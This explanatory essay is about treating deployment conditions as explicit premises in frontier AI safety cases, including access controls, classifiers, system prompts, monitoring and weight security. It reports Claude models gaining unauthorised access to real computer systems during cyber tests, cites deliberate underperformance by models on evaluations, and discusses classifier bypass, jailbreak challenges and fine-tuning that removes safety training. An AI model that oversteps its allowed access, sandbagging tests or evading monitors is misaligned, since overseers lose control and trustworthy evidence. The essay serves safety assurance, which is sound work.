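# Deployment assumptions as explicit premises in frontier AI safety cases

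## What a safety case claims, and about which system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular operating environment. For decades, British engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, petrochemical sites, railways and military equipment. Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

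A much-quoted definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), under which a contractor must argue that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". Safe here means free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so a safe system may still carry some risk. The claim also covers only the stated application and environment. Suppose a manufacturer shows that a vehicle is acceptably safe on roads, below a certain speed and with its load centred. If the owner then drives it across rough ground with the load on one side, the safety case no longer covers the vehicle, although every test result in it is still correct.

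*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases in Britain to 1965, in the nuclear industry. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) links their spread to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly shown safety by following design rules, which critics said did not push anyone to assess the system as a whole. A safety case makes the company explain why its own design is safe enough. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and some critics think they create false confidence because an adequate one is hard to write or review. Most practitioners nonetheless consider them effective.

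### Claim, argument and evidence

The top-level claim of a safety case is the statement that the whole document has to establish. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, it is that an AI system does not pose unacceptable risk in its deployment context. They define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Narrower claims together imply the top-level claim, and evidence supports the narrowest of them. This evidence can be almost anything observable, such as test results, expert judgements or records of a company's procedures.

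The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. A model's low score on a set of biology questions is evidence, but it supports releasing the model only if the developer can also argue that the questions test what an attacker would need to know, and that the testers tried as hard as an attacker would to get good answers from the model. Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer and say reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. Authors often draw the argument's structure as a diagram, using one of several notations.

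In UK defence, the contractor usually writes the safety case and the Ministry of Defence's project team owns it. The ministry's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), tells contractors not to work alone, since users know things about operation that contractors do not. A safety committee reviews the summary report, together with an independent auditor if the project has one, and an official with delegated responsibility for safety authorises it. For land systems, the person responsible for the equipment in use also signs it. The ministry can also require a "command summary", a short document that lists the assumptions and limitations for safe use so that the commanding officer can keep to them.

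Buhl and colleagues propose a similar process for frontier AI. The developer writes the case, a separate internal team or an outside body reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides. But a chatbot released to the public has no equivalent of the commanding officer, a single person who runs it, knows its limits and can order others to stay within them.

### One model in many settings

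A military aircraft's operating context is concrete enough to fit a checklist, and *MASSC Issue 3*, a UK manual on air system safety cases, includes one. The context for a frontier AI model is harder to specify. Buhl and colleagues use "operational context" to mean roughly the setting in which people use the model, especially who can access it and how. They expect that this will often involve a great many users doing open-ended things. When it does, nobody can assess every risk scenario individually.

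Buhl and colleagues ask whoever writes a safety case to state its scope. The scope should specify the system and its intended deployment, including whether the developer will release the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) or offer access only through an interface. It should also separate later changes that the safety case already covers from those that require a new one, and list any other limits, such as an expiry date, an excluded use, or an assumption that a safeguard resists attack. In their sketch of a safety case, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The sketch allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. If the gains exceed that allowance, the developer must prepare a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues think developers of more capable systems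 may have to narrow the scope and write a safety case for each application instead of one for general release.

Current products show that the same weights can be deployed in very different settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the company's tests before release, covers two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to anyone and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. It also powers a product that scans customers' code for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic runs it internally under monitoring. The previous generation came in the same two forms. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), described Mythos 5 as "the same model without those safety classifiers", which are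 separate programs that screen the model's inputs or outputs.

A single configuration can also reach its users by many routes. The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists subscription plans, a coding tool, a developer interface and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On Google's platform, Anthropic manages some Claude models and Google manages others. In most of Anthropic's own applications, a query that triggers the biology or cybersecurity safeguards goes automatically to a less capable model, but customers of the developer interface have to configure that fallback themselves. Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. For now, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention, until a system is ready that does the monitoring inside the customer's own infrastructure.

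Some conditions apply to a model wherever a customer obtains it. AWS (2026) notes that Anthropic has put Fable 5.1 in a category with additional data-retention, safety-review and access policies of this kind. Other conditions apply to only one product. When Anthropic tested the 5.1 model on its own chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing text that an operator places ahead of the user's messages) improved the handling of harmful requests. A developer who measured refusals there and then argued about the interface without those instructions would be using evidence about one system to support a claim about another. Anthropic states in each section of the card which configuration it tested, and anyone building a safety case on the results would need that information.

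### The model and the system around it

A safety case for frontier AI has to cover more than the model's weights. The Ministry of Defence defines a system as a combination of elements with defined boundaries that may include personnel, procedures and data as well as equipment. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) applies this idea to AI, using the term "AI macrosystem" for a collection of advanced AI models, other software and humans. Its example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the protocols for changing the scope of the deployment.

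The deployment setting is the environment the macrosystem interacts with, such as users, online services and physical infrastructure. Use inside the developer's own company also counts as deployment. The deployment window is how long the macrosystem operates in that setting, and extending it requires a new assessment. In these terms, Clymer and colleagues say a safety case has to show that the probability of the AI systems causing a catastrophe in this setting and during this window is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%.

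Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think this starts too late. In their field, a safety case begins with the first stages of development and continues until decommissioning. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that a record of test flights without a crash would not be enough. They criticise the deployment window by name for separating the decision to release a system from everything that came before it. Clymer and colleagues mention that their framework could extend to decisions about training, but they don't develop the idea. The objection is sound with respect to evidence, since a developer's choices in training directly affect what the model can do. But the deployment setting matters just as much as before, because even a carefully designed aircraft has limits on where and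 how a pilot may fly it.

A deployment condition is a fact about how, where or by whom a model is run that must be true for the safety argument to hold. Examples are "only vetted organisations can use the version with relaxed safeguards" and "nobody outside the company holds a copy of the weights". The deployment envelope is the full set of conditions within which the top-level claim is made. Where the author draws the boundary of the system affects who can vouch for a condition. A developer can test and monitor a classifier that runs on its own servers, but if a customer has to switch the classifier on, the developer is relying on the customer to do so.

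### Four kinds of argument

Some kinds of argument make a safety case more dependent on its setting than others. Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds, and explain them by asking why a robber would not steal a diamond.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the AI systems cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting. This type of argument depends least on the setting. Clymer and colleagues want it to hold even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. The claim can still become false over time, because users build better supporting software around a model and anyone with the weights can train it further. A developer therefore needs either a wide margin between the model's capabilities and dangerous ones, or a way to keep checking the model and to withdraw it. Withdrawal works only while the weights are secure.

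A control argument is an argument that the systems cannot cause the harm given the measures around them. It holds only while those measures are in place. If somebody steals the weights and runs the model without its monitors, the argument fails, however well the monitors worked in testing. Clymer and colleagues therefore make secure weights a prerequisite.

In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the systems would not cause the harm even though they could. Clymer and colleagues require secure weights here too; a thief could presumably retrain the good behaviour away. The developer must also show that the systems will behave in use as they did in tests. They may not if, for instance, the public puts far more effort than the testers did into finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules.

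In a deference argument, credible AI advisers assert that the systems are safe. This argument depends on the deployment setting indirectly, because the advisers have to be right about the deployment they are judging. The developer also has to argue that the advisers are trustworthy.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four kinds of argument in roughly this order as models improved, because a model that can do half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues also doubted that inability arguments would last. For some harms, they already no longer hold. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The second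 judgement is in effect an inability claim, and it would still hold fairly well if the deployment setting changed. Anthropic cannot make such a claim about known weapons, so the case for general release has to rest on safeguards, on who has access to the version without them, and on the security of the weights.

Arguments about frontier AI now depend heavily on deployment conditions of this kind, which raises two questions. How should a safety case's author record a deployment condition so that a reviewer can see that the argument needs it and who has to show that it is true? If the condition turns out to be false, how much of the top-level claim still holds?

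## Context, assumption, supported claim or defeater: four ways to record a deployment condition

Suppose a developer places an output classifier between a model and its users to block harmful responses. In tests it catches nearly all of them, and the developer concludes that the public cannot get such responses from the model. That conclusion depends on the deployment condition that every response passes through the classifier. If some responses bypass it, the test results are still accurate, but they don't apply to those responses.

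A safety case can record this condition in four ways: as context, which is part of the description of the system; as an assumption, which readers are asked to accept without evidence; as a claim supported by evidence; or as a defeater, which is a reason to doubt the condition. The wording may hardly differ between these forms, but the choice determines who has to show that the condition holds, and what a reviewer can object to if nobody has.

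### Context and assumptions in Goal Structuring Notation

The distinction between context and assumption is clearest in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of diagramming arguments developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definitions are in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers.

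A GSN diagram has six main elements. A goal is a claim, such as "the public version of the model does not give users instructions for making a nerve agent". A strategy explains how several smaller goals support a larger one, for instance by taking each type of attack in turn. A solution is a reference to evidence, such as a test report. Goals, strategies and solutions together connect the evidence to the top-level claim.

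Context, assumptions and justifications sit beside that chain, attached to a goal or a strategy. Context is information a reader needs to interpret the claim, given as a short statement or a reference to a document. An assumption is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". A justification is the author's reason for including a claim or choosing an approach, for example that an industry standard permits it. GSN uses a hollow diamond underneath a goal to show that the author has not yet argued for it. The diamond means that support is missing, whereas an assumption is a statement the author does not intend to support in this argument.

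Context defines what the claim is about. If the author defines the system as "the model served through our own interface, with the output classifier screening every request", the top-level claim covers only that arrangement. An assumption doesn't change the subject of the claim, but the author asserts the claim only on the condition that the assumption is true. If the live service doesn't match the context, the safety case may still be sound, but it is about a different system. A false assumption instead undermines the argument, even though the case is about the right system.

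Under the standard, context and assumptions apply to everything beneath the goal they are attached to, while a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. The author therefore doesn't have to repeat context and assumptions, but one oval near the top of a large diagram can support dozens of claims on pages where it doesn't appear. A reviewer who receives only one of those pages may not know that the condition exists.

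Engineers have also disagreed about what putting something in a context element commits them to. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, took a standard example in which the claim "control system is acceptably safe to operate" has the system's definition as its context. This could mean that the system in operation matches the definition. It could also mean only that the definition identifies which system the argument is about, or that it is there for anyone who wants details. There is something to check only under the first reading.

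Graydon imagines two reviewers who divide a large argument between them. One reads a context element as the explanation of a term and sees nothing to verify. The other, working further down the argument, takes it as a claim that a colleague has already verified, so neither checks it. In a second example, closer to deployment, a document cited as context describes the operating environment. A reader assumes the review has confirmed that people will use the system that way, but the reviewer thought the description only set the scope.

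Graydon proposes using context only for definitions that a reader could substitute for the defined term throughout the argument. In a reworked case for an insulin pump, "routine use" is defined as use according to the user's guide, to treat the conditions listed in a guideline. Anything that could turn out false, such as the completeness of the list of hazards, becomes a goal and needs support. Graydon was writing about the first version of the standard. The ambiguity remains in the 2021 version, which still allows context to be a statement and describes such a statement as making an assertion.

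In the classifier example, Graydon's rule lets the author put "The system means the model with every response screened" in a context element, because it is a definition and nobody can object that it is false. "The service our customers use today is that system" is a factual claim, so the author should not put it there.

### Side-claims and the burden of proof

The other common notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which has no context element. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses CAE for a draft case about cyberattacks because it is simpler to read than GSN. When a step in a CAE argument depends on a further condition, the developer can record that condition as a side-claim. In one of the paper's examples, a developer infers that a model is bad at finding software vulnerabilities because it fails a set of tasks that test this skill. The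 side-claim is that the tasks and test conditions are representative of the real world.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) set a stricter standard for such arguments. They want every reasoning step in the finished case to be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the upper claim must be true. Steps in ordinary safety arguments often make the upper claim only likely. An author can usually close this gap by adding a side-claim, which the author must then establish like any other claim. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people sometimes call a side-claim an "assumption". This can be confusing, because in GSN an assumption is a claim that the author does not support.

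Under the stricter rule, a reviewer can object that "the classifier blocks the dangerous responses it screens" does not imply "users receive no dangerous responses". The author then has to add the missing premise, that every response goes through the classifier before it reaches a user. Under a looser standard of argument, the team might never have written that premise down, because everybody took it for granted.

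For gaps in a draft, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder side-claim along the lines of "something missing here", which formally completes the step but stays visibly unsupported until someone deals with it. A developer still waiting for a cloud partner to describe its routing could use this placeholder to avoid presenting the condition as settled.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask more of the evidence than that it should fit the claim. It should be much more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if the claim is false. One measure they discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the two probabilities. If *p* is the probability of seeing the evidence when the claim is true, and *q* the probability of seeing it when the claim is false, the measure is:

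$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

A result near 1 means the evidence is strong, and a result near 0 means it has little or no value. Suppose the developer produces a log in which every entry has a verdict from the classifier. If the classifier itself writes the log, a request that bypassed it would leave no entry, so the log would look the same whether or not the claim was true. Both probabilities would be close to 1, and the measure would be close to 0. A better test would compare the number of responses the model produced with the number of verdicts. If the totals would match with probability 0.95 when the claim is true and 0.05 when it is false, the measure is 0.9. These figures are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against assigning numbers here, but asking whether the evidence could have come out differently takes little effort.

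CAE lets authors leave some side-claims unsupported. Goemans and colleagues leave three of theirs as assumptions without evidence, and these are not equally safe to assume. One is that every cyberattack is either conventional or novel, which is true by definition because "novel" here means "not conventional". Another is that there are only two key reasons why testers might underestimate a model, inadequate effort by the testers and deliberate underperformance by the model. This could well be false, yet it has the same status in the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes a related method, eliminative argumentation, which has a separate mark for steps that are true by definition. With such a mark, a reviewer could skip those steps and spend time on the other assumptions. No deployment condition would qualify for it,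 because a claim about how people run a model could always turn out to be false.

### Defeaters and how a team deals with them

A defeater is a recorded reason for doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters by what they challenge. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, for example, that a customer received unscreened responses last week. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance because the logs are incomplete. An undercutting defeater challenges the step from evidence to claim. For example, the tests may have been thorough, but engineers have since changed how requests reach the model, so the results no longer support the claim.

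GSN now has something similar. Its extension for challenges, described in *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025), lets a reviewer direct a defeater at any element of the diagram, including context and assumptions, and mark that element as in doubt or defeated. A reviewer can therefore contest an assumption even though the author was not required to give evidence for it.

Barrett and colleagues applied a later version of Assurance 2.0, in which a team handles a defeater roughly as follows.

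1. Someone writes down the doubt and attaches it to a particular claim, piece of reasoning or item of evidence. The affected claim now counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level claim.
2. The team investigates. It builds a small argument about the doubt itself and gathers evidence for and against it.
3. If the doubt proves mistaken, the team refutes the defeater, and the claim is supported again unless other defeaters remain.
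4. If the doubt proves correct, the team sustains the defeater, and the developer has to change the system or the argument. With the classifier, this could mean sending a stray route through it or narrowing the top-level claim to exclude that route.
5. If a minor doubt survives those changes, someone assesses the risk and decides whether to accept it as a residual doubt.

An investigation may also end without an answer, which leaves the claim unsupported but not shown to be false. The classifier may be screening every response, even though the developer does not yet have enough evidence to say so.

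Teams are not well placed to find defeaters in their own safety cases, because they want to release the system. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the team, then colleagues outside the team, then people outside the company each review the case with the explicit aim of finding flaws. They compare this to a court, where nobody expects the defence lawyer to be impartial because the prosecutor argues the other side. They also cite a missile defence system that outside reviewers found could launch by accident. Someone involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. Outside reviewers have also examined a safety case by Google DeepMind, which a later section covers. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and suggest asking a separate team to write a "countercase", a full argument that the top-level claim is false.

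*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that all safety engineers question their own arguments but often do it implicitly. If they don't write their doubts down, a later reviewer can't tell whether the team considered a second route around the classifier and ruled it out, or never thought of it.

The goal is what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence. The team must have attended to every doubt it has identified, and must be sure that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. This is not certainty, because some doubts will remain, but the team has examined each of them and made a conscious decision about it. Confidence stops being indefeasible if someone knows of a doubt and has not dealt with it, or if there may be doubts nobody knows about. A reviewer can check whether the team has dealt with the doubts on its list. It is much harder to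 judge whether the list is complete, so in practice the reviewer has to ask how hard the team looked and who did the looking.

Deployment conditions fit a little awkwardly into this scheme because the kinds of residual doubt in Assurance 2.0 concern the quality of the reasoning and the evidence. Barrett and colleagues tentatively add "contextual doubt", which comes from external factors that significantly affect safety but that the developer cannot control. If customers have to switch on the classifier themselves, the developer's doubt about whether they will is of this kind. More careful reasoning or more testing of the classifier won't remove it.

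### The classifier condition in all four forms

The table gives possible wordings for the classifier condition and what a reviewer could reasonably ask for in each case.

| Form | What the author writes | What a reviewer may demand |
|---|---|---|
| Context | "The system" means the model served with the output classifier screening every request. | A precise definition, and test results that come from this system and not a different configuration. |
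| Assumption | We assume that every request passes through the output classifier. | A reason to find this plausible, and the name of whoever is supposed to confirm it. |
| Supported claim | Every request passes through the output classifier. Evidence: the routing design, attempts to bypass the classifier, and a count of responses against verdicts. | Recent evidence that covers every route and would have looked different if the claim were false. |
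| Defeater | Requests from a partner's cloud platform may reach the model without passing through the classifier. | The result of the investigation, the reasons for it, and a decision about any doubt that remains. |

Recording a deployment condition as context neither claims nor shows that the live service meets it. If engineers have exempted one large customer from screening, the safety case is still correct but doesn't cover that customer. This gap is hard to see because it lies outside the stated scope, and a board member who reads only the top-level claim could easily take it to be about the product on sale. Somebody has to compare the definition with the service as it runs, but recording the condition as context doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so.

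An assumption at least makes the gap visible. The author's claim is conditional, and anyone who relies on it has to find out whether the condition is true. Adelard, which makes safety case software, suggests using explicit assumptions for matters that another party will address. That makes sense when a customer runs the classifier and knows that the developer is relying on it, but it is a poor choice when the developer runs the classifier and could check for itself. The diagram looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer should ask why the author has not tried to support the assumption.

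A supported claim puts the burden of proof on the author, where Buhl and colleagues thought it belonged for frontier AI. But a claim with evidence can look finished even when the evidence has gaps. The claim here covers "every request", and a large test on the developer's own website shows little about requests from a partner's platform. The classifier might also time out under heavy load and let responses through. "Passes through" is ambiguous too, because a response can pass through a classifier that an engineer has set to record problems without blocking anything. The claim is then literally true, but the conclusion drawn from it is false. Barrett and colleagues include this kind of shift in meaning in their checklist of defeaters as "equivocation".

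A developer who records a defeater must answer a specific doubt before claiming support, and a specific doubt is easier to investigate than a general worry. An engineer who reads "Requests from the partner's platform may skip the classifier" knows where to look. But the record includes only doubts that somebody thought of and was willing to write down. An author can also fill it with easy objections, refute them all and appear thorough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes a standard record for every defeater, with the reason for raising or dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgement and the severity if the doubt is right. The reasons matter most for dismissed defeaters, since a reviewer would otherwise have only the author's word that the doubt was unfounded.

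An author can combine these forms. For a condition this important, it makes sense to define the system in the context, claim separately that the live service matches that definition, support that claim, and record any remaining doubts as defeaters. Only the parts that someone else has to settle should stay as assumptions, and that person or company should know about them.

### The claim that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day

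The template by Goemans and colleagues is an inability argument about cyber risk, the kind of argument that should depend least on the deployment setting. This holds for conventional cyberattacks, where the claim is that the model would not help attackers in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The argument depends more on the setting for novel attacks, because nobody can test a model's ability to carry out an attack that nobody has thought of.

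The template therefore relies on the developer to handle novel attacks after release by monitoring for them, revising the safety case if any appear, and taking the model offline in an emergency. So even a case about what the model is unable to do contains deployment conditions. One is that the developer can still withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues point out that this is not true of a model with open weights, because people can copy and redistribute it.

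Goemans and colleagues record two defeaters here. A novel attack could cause harm before the monitors can notice and respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or take it off the market. The template resolves neither defeater, and they say a full safety case should set out the mitigations.

The one-day figure comes from Barrett and colleagues, who expanded this part of the template into a hypothetical example. In it, incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day. The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection, and takes the system offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false. The longest time from attack to shutdown is therefore seven days, provided a side-claim holds that these activities follow each other without delay. A further claim is that a novel attack using AI would not cause more than $1 billion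 of harm in those seven days.

The defeater against the one-day claim is that some novel attacks went undetected for many weeks even before attackers had AI. Barrett and colleagues think an investigation would quite probably sustain this defeater, since attackers work hard to avoid detection. They say the case has failed to establish its top-level claim if the doubt is significant and the developer can neither remove nor mitigate it.

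To illustrate residual doubts, they then suppose that the only remaining doubt is a minor one about how quickly the monitors detect an attack. Under Assurance 2.0, the team would ignore speed when weighing the evidence that the monitors can detect attacks, and would decide separately whether to accept the risk of slow detection.

This works as an illustration, but a real reviewer should not accept it, because the claim is about detection speed. Without "within one day", the claim is only that the monitors eventually detect novel attacks, and the seven-day limit no longer follows. If detection took three weeks, the model would stay online for 27 days. The same doubt about the monitoring weakens the $1 billion limit on harm, because Barrett and colleagues base that figure on losses from past attacks in the seven days after detection, which excludes losses in the weeks before it.

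Barrett and colleagues identify a deeper difficulty, which they call a conundrum. Before accepting a residual doubt, somebody has to assess how likely the harm is and how bad it could be. But here the harm would come from an attack that nobody has foreseen, which is why the template relied on monitoring. They expect the same problem with other kinds of harm from frontier AI, and suggest that developers may have to argue from resilience instead, by showing that the damage stays tolerable even when something unforeseen happens.

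Barrett and colleagues also gave the example's one-day claim a probability of 0.6 in light of its evidence, the revision claim 0.9, the shutdown claim 0.8, and each of the four side-claims between 0.7 and 0.9. If all seven are independent, multiplying them gives 0.17 for the seven-day claim. Refuting the monitoring defeater would raise the one-day claim to 0.85 and the seven-day claim to 0.25. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts instead, gives a lower bound of zero. To reach 95% for the seven-day claim, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%. All the inputs are made up, so the totals don't describe any real model. The 99.3% figure is still informative because it depends only on the structure of the argument, which requires all seven claims to be true.

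In a separate experiment, they asked 50 simulated experts, instances of the language model GPT-4o mini given different roles, how likely each defeater in the original template was to be sustained. The estimates were 71% for monitoring being too slow and 67% for developers being reluctant to shut a model down. Over ten runs, the standard deviation was about six percentage points for both, which shows that the model's answers are consistent but not that they are correct. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the method had been better calibrated than the site's own forecasters. That gives it some support, though questions with a recorded yes or no answer are much easier to score than a question about what executives will do under pressure.

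### Open defeaters and the decision to deploy

Under Assurance 2.0 as Barrett and colleagues apply it, the top-level claim has no support until the team has refuted every defeater or accepted what is left as a residual doubt. A developer who followed this rule strictly would not deploy while any doubt still awaited investigation. The rule is attractive for deployment conditions because a single unscreened route can make the classifier's test results irrelevant to the people most likely to use that route, however well the author has supported everything else. It also works against the developer's incentives, because the model stays unreleased if time runs out before anyone has answered a doubt.

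A safety case for a general-purpose model can be doubted in a great many places, and each new reviewer will find more. If every open defeater delays release by the same amount, whatever its importance, the people writing the case have a reason not to look very hard for them. A thorough team would also face a longer delay than a careless one because it had written down more doubts.

Goemans and colleagues accordingly call for research on ranking defeaters by importance, so that developers can see where the argument is weakest. Barrett and colleagues offer a method. Doubts that affect the logic of the argument come first, followed by doubts that would force large changes to the system or the case. The rest get a score:

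$$\text{priority} = \frac{w_P \times \text{probability} + w_I \times \text{impact}}{w_E \times \text{effort}}$$

Probability is the chance that the team will sustain the defeater, impact is the gain in confidence from refuting it, and effort is the work needed to find out. The team chooses the weights *w*. With all weights at 1, the monitoring defeater scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. A second defeater in the example, that executives under pressure might not follow the shutdown protocol, scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85, so the team should look at monitoring first.

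In this example the probabilities are roughly ten to twenty times as large as the impacts, so the impacts hardly affect the result. Barrett and colleagues advise teams to test how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. More seriously, the formula has no term for how much harm would follow if the doubt were correct, so an unlikely but catastrophic problem that is expensive to investigate ends up near the bottom. This does little damage if the team is going to work through the whole list anyway, but the ranking would be a bad way to choose which doubts to leave open at release.

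Barrett and colleagues propose the ranking only to set the order of work, and they still require the team to resolve every defeater in the end. The two positions therefore differ mainly on what may count as a residual doubt. For Bloomfield and Rushby, it is a doubt that people have examined and made a decision about, so a defeater that was left at the bottom of the list until the release date doesn't qualify.

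On that test, the classifier and the monitoring call for different treatment. A developer that controls the routing can usually find out whether some requests skip the classifier, so it has little excuse for releasing the model with that defeater open. But no investigation will show that monitors can catch every attack nobody has yet imagined. The developer can instead change the system, for example by reducing the model's ability to cause novel attacks or by giving an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions, as Barrett and colleagues suggest. Otherwise somebody has to accept a risk of unknown size. That may sometimes be defensible, but the executives or regulators who decide should see it described as a decision to take a risk. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving them a visual summary of confidence, possibly with a signed statement in which an evaluator confirms, among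 other things, having actively explored doubts about the case.

Ranking is most useful once a model is in use, when new doubts will arrive from users, researchers and the developer's own data (a later section covers arguments that developers update from such data). Withdrawing the model at every new doubt would be impractical, and the sooner the team finds the serious ones, the less time people are exposed to the risk. A report that one platform's requests are skipping the classifier should go to the top of the list whatever its score, because until someone checks it, nobody knows whether the safety case describes the running service.

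## Access controls, system prompts, monitoring and weight security as premises

Arguments for releasing a frontier model usually depend on who can use it, what system prompt it runs under, who monitors its use and who holds its weights. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies that twelve companies had published for such models by March 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of the policies included measures to protect the weights, and eleven included measures against misuse of a deployed model. But a general commitment such as "we restrict access" is too vague to serve as a premise. A reviewer could check a more specific claim, such as "only the 40 organisations on this list can use the version without classifiers".

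Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) comes close to stating its premises. In it, the company argues that its safeguards are sufficient for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4, released that May, was the first model it treated as belonging to this category. Anthropic acknowledges that its argument "rests on several assumptions" and lists what it will watch in case they stop being true.

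### Access: users, fine-tuning and tools

Access covers who can use the model and with which safeguards, whether they can fine-tune it (train the finished model further on new examples), and which tools and networks it can use. A usable premise might be: "Only organisations we have vetted can use the model without its classifiers. No customer can fine-tune it unless we screen the training data. In this product the model can run code, but it has no connection to the open internet."

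The argument needs this premise when it moves from what testers could do to what attackers can do. Anthropic ran a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model behind classifiers. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight, and those four needed about 50 hours on average. The result says something about attackers only if they face classifiers too. (They don't face quite the same ones. Anthropic used earlier classifiers in the challenge, and warns that the smaller ones in its live service may be less robust.)

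Anthropic exempts some users with a legitimate need from its classifiers, after staff have checked the organisation, its record of following the rules and its information security. The company recognises that an attacker could pass the vetting or steal an API key, the code that identifies a customer's software, from an exempt customer. It therefore monitors exempt users, sets security requirements for them and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys. A safety case needs evidence of that continuing work as well as the vetting records, because vetting only establishes who the customer was on the day of approval and a valid key doesn't prove who is using it.

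An access premise came into doubt in April 2026. Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos model to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, because of concern that hackers could exploit it. Bloomberg then reported that a few unauthorised people had gained access. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* recounts that the company confirmed a day later that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had found no sign of a breach beyond that environment. If the report was right, the list of approved companies was still accurate but no longer covered everyone using the model.

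Fine-tuning rights can weaken a safety case more than one intruder can. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by an industry body, cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were sometimes enough to undo a model's safety training. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says a model might not pass its required attack tests if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation. A developer that sells fine-tuning therefore can't assume that refusal results from the original model still hold. The Frontier Model Forum suggests screening the training data and testing the model before and after fine-tuning. Without the second test, the developer may not learn that the model has stopped refusing harmful requests. Classifiers on the developer's own servers can keep working even then, which is a good reason to list safeguards in the model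 separately from those around it.

Tools matter most when a developer has deliberately removed the other safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards and reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. Running a model without these safeguards can be reasonable in a sealed environment, but the case for doing so then depends almost entirely on the environment staying sealed, and whoever configures it can make a mistake that opens it.

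### The system prompt: present, tested and obeyed

An author who writes "the model runs under our safety instructions" may mean any of three things:

- Every request reaches the model with a system prompt attached.
- The text of that prompt is the text the developer tested.
- The model does what the prompt tells it to do.

Arguments that use test results from a model with a system prompt need all three. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has relied heavily on such results. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) calls instructions in the system prompt xAI's "primary safeguard" against tendencies such as deception and manipulation. xAI also put its policy on refusing harmful requests in the system prompt, and found that Grok answered far fewer of them as a result.

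xAI reported two incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok that replies to posts on X ran under instructions it should not have had. Its first statement, reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, says that at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered the prompt without authorisation so that Grok would give a particular response on a political topic. People who asked about unrelated matters got remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the person had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, and it promised more checks, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of Grok's prompts.

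Users spotted the fault, and Grok was back to normal within hours. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI did not explain how the change had gone unnoticed at first. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored sources.

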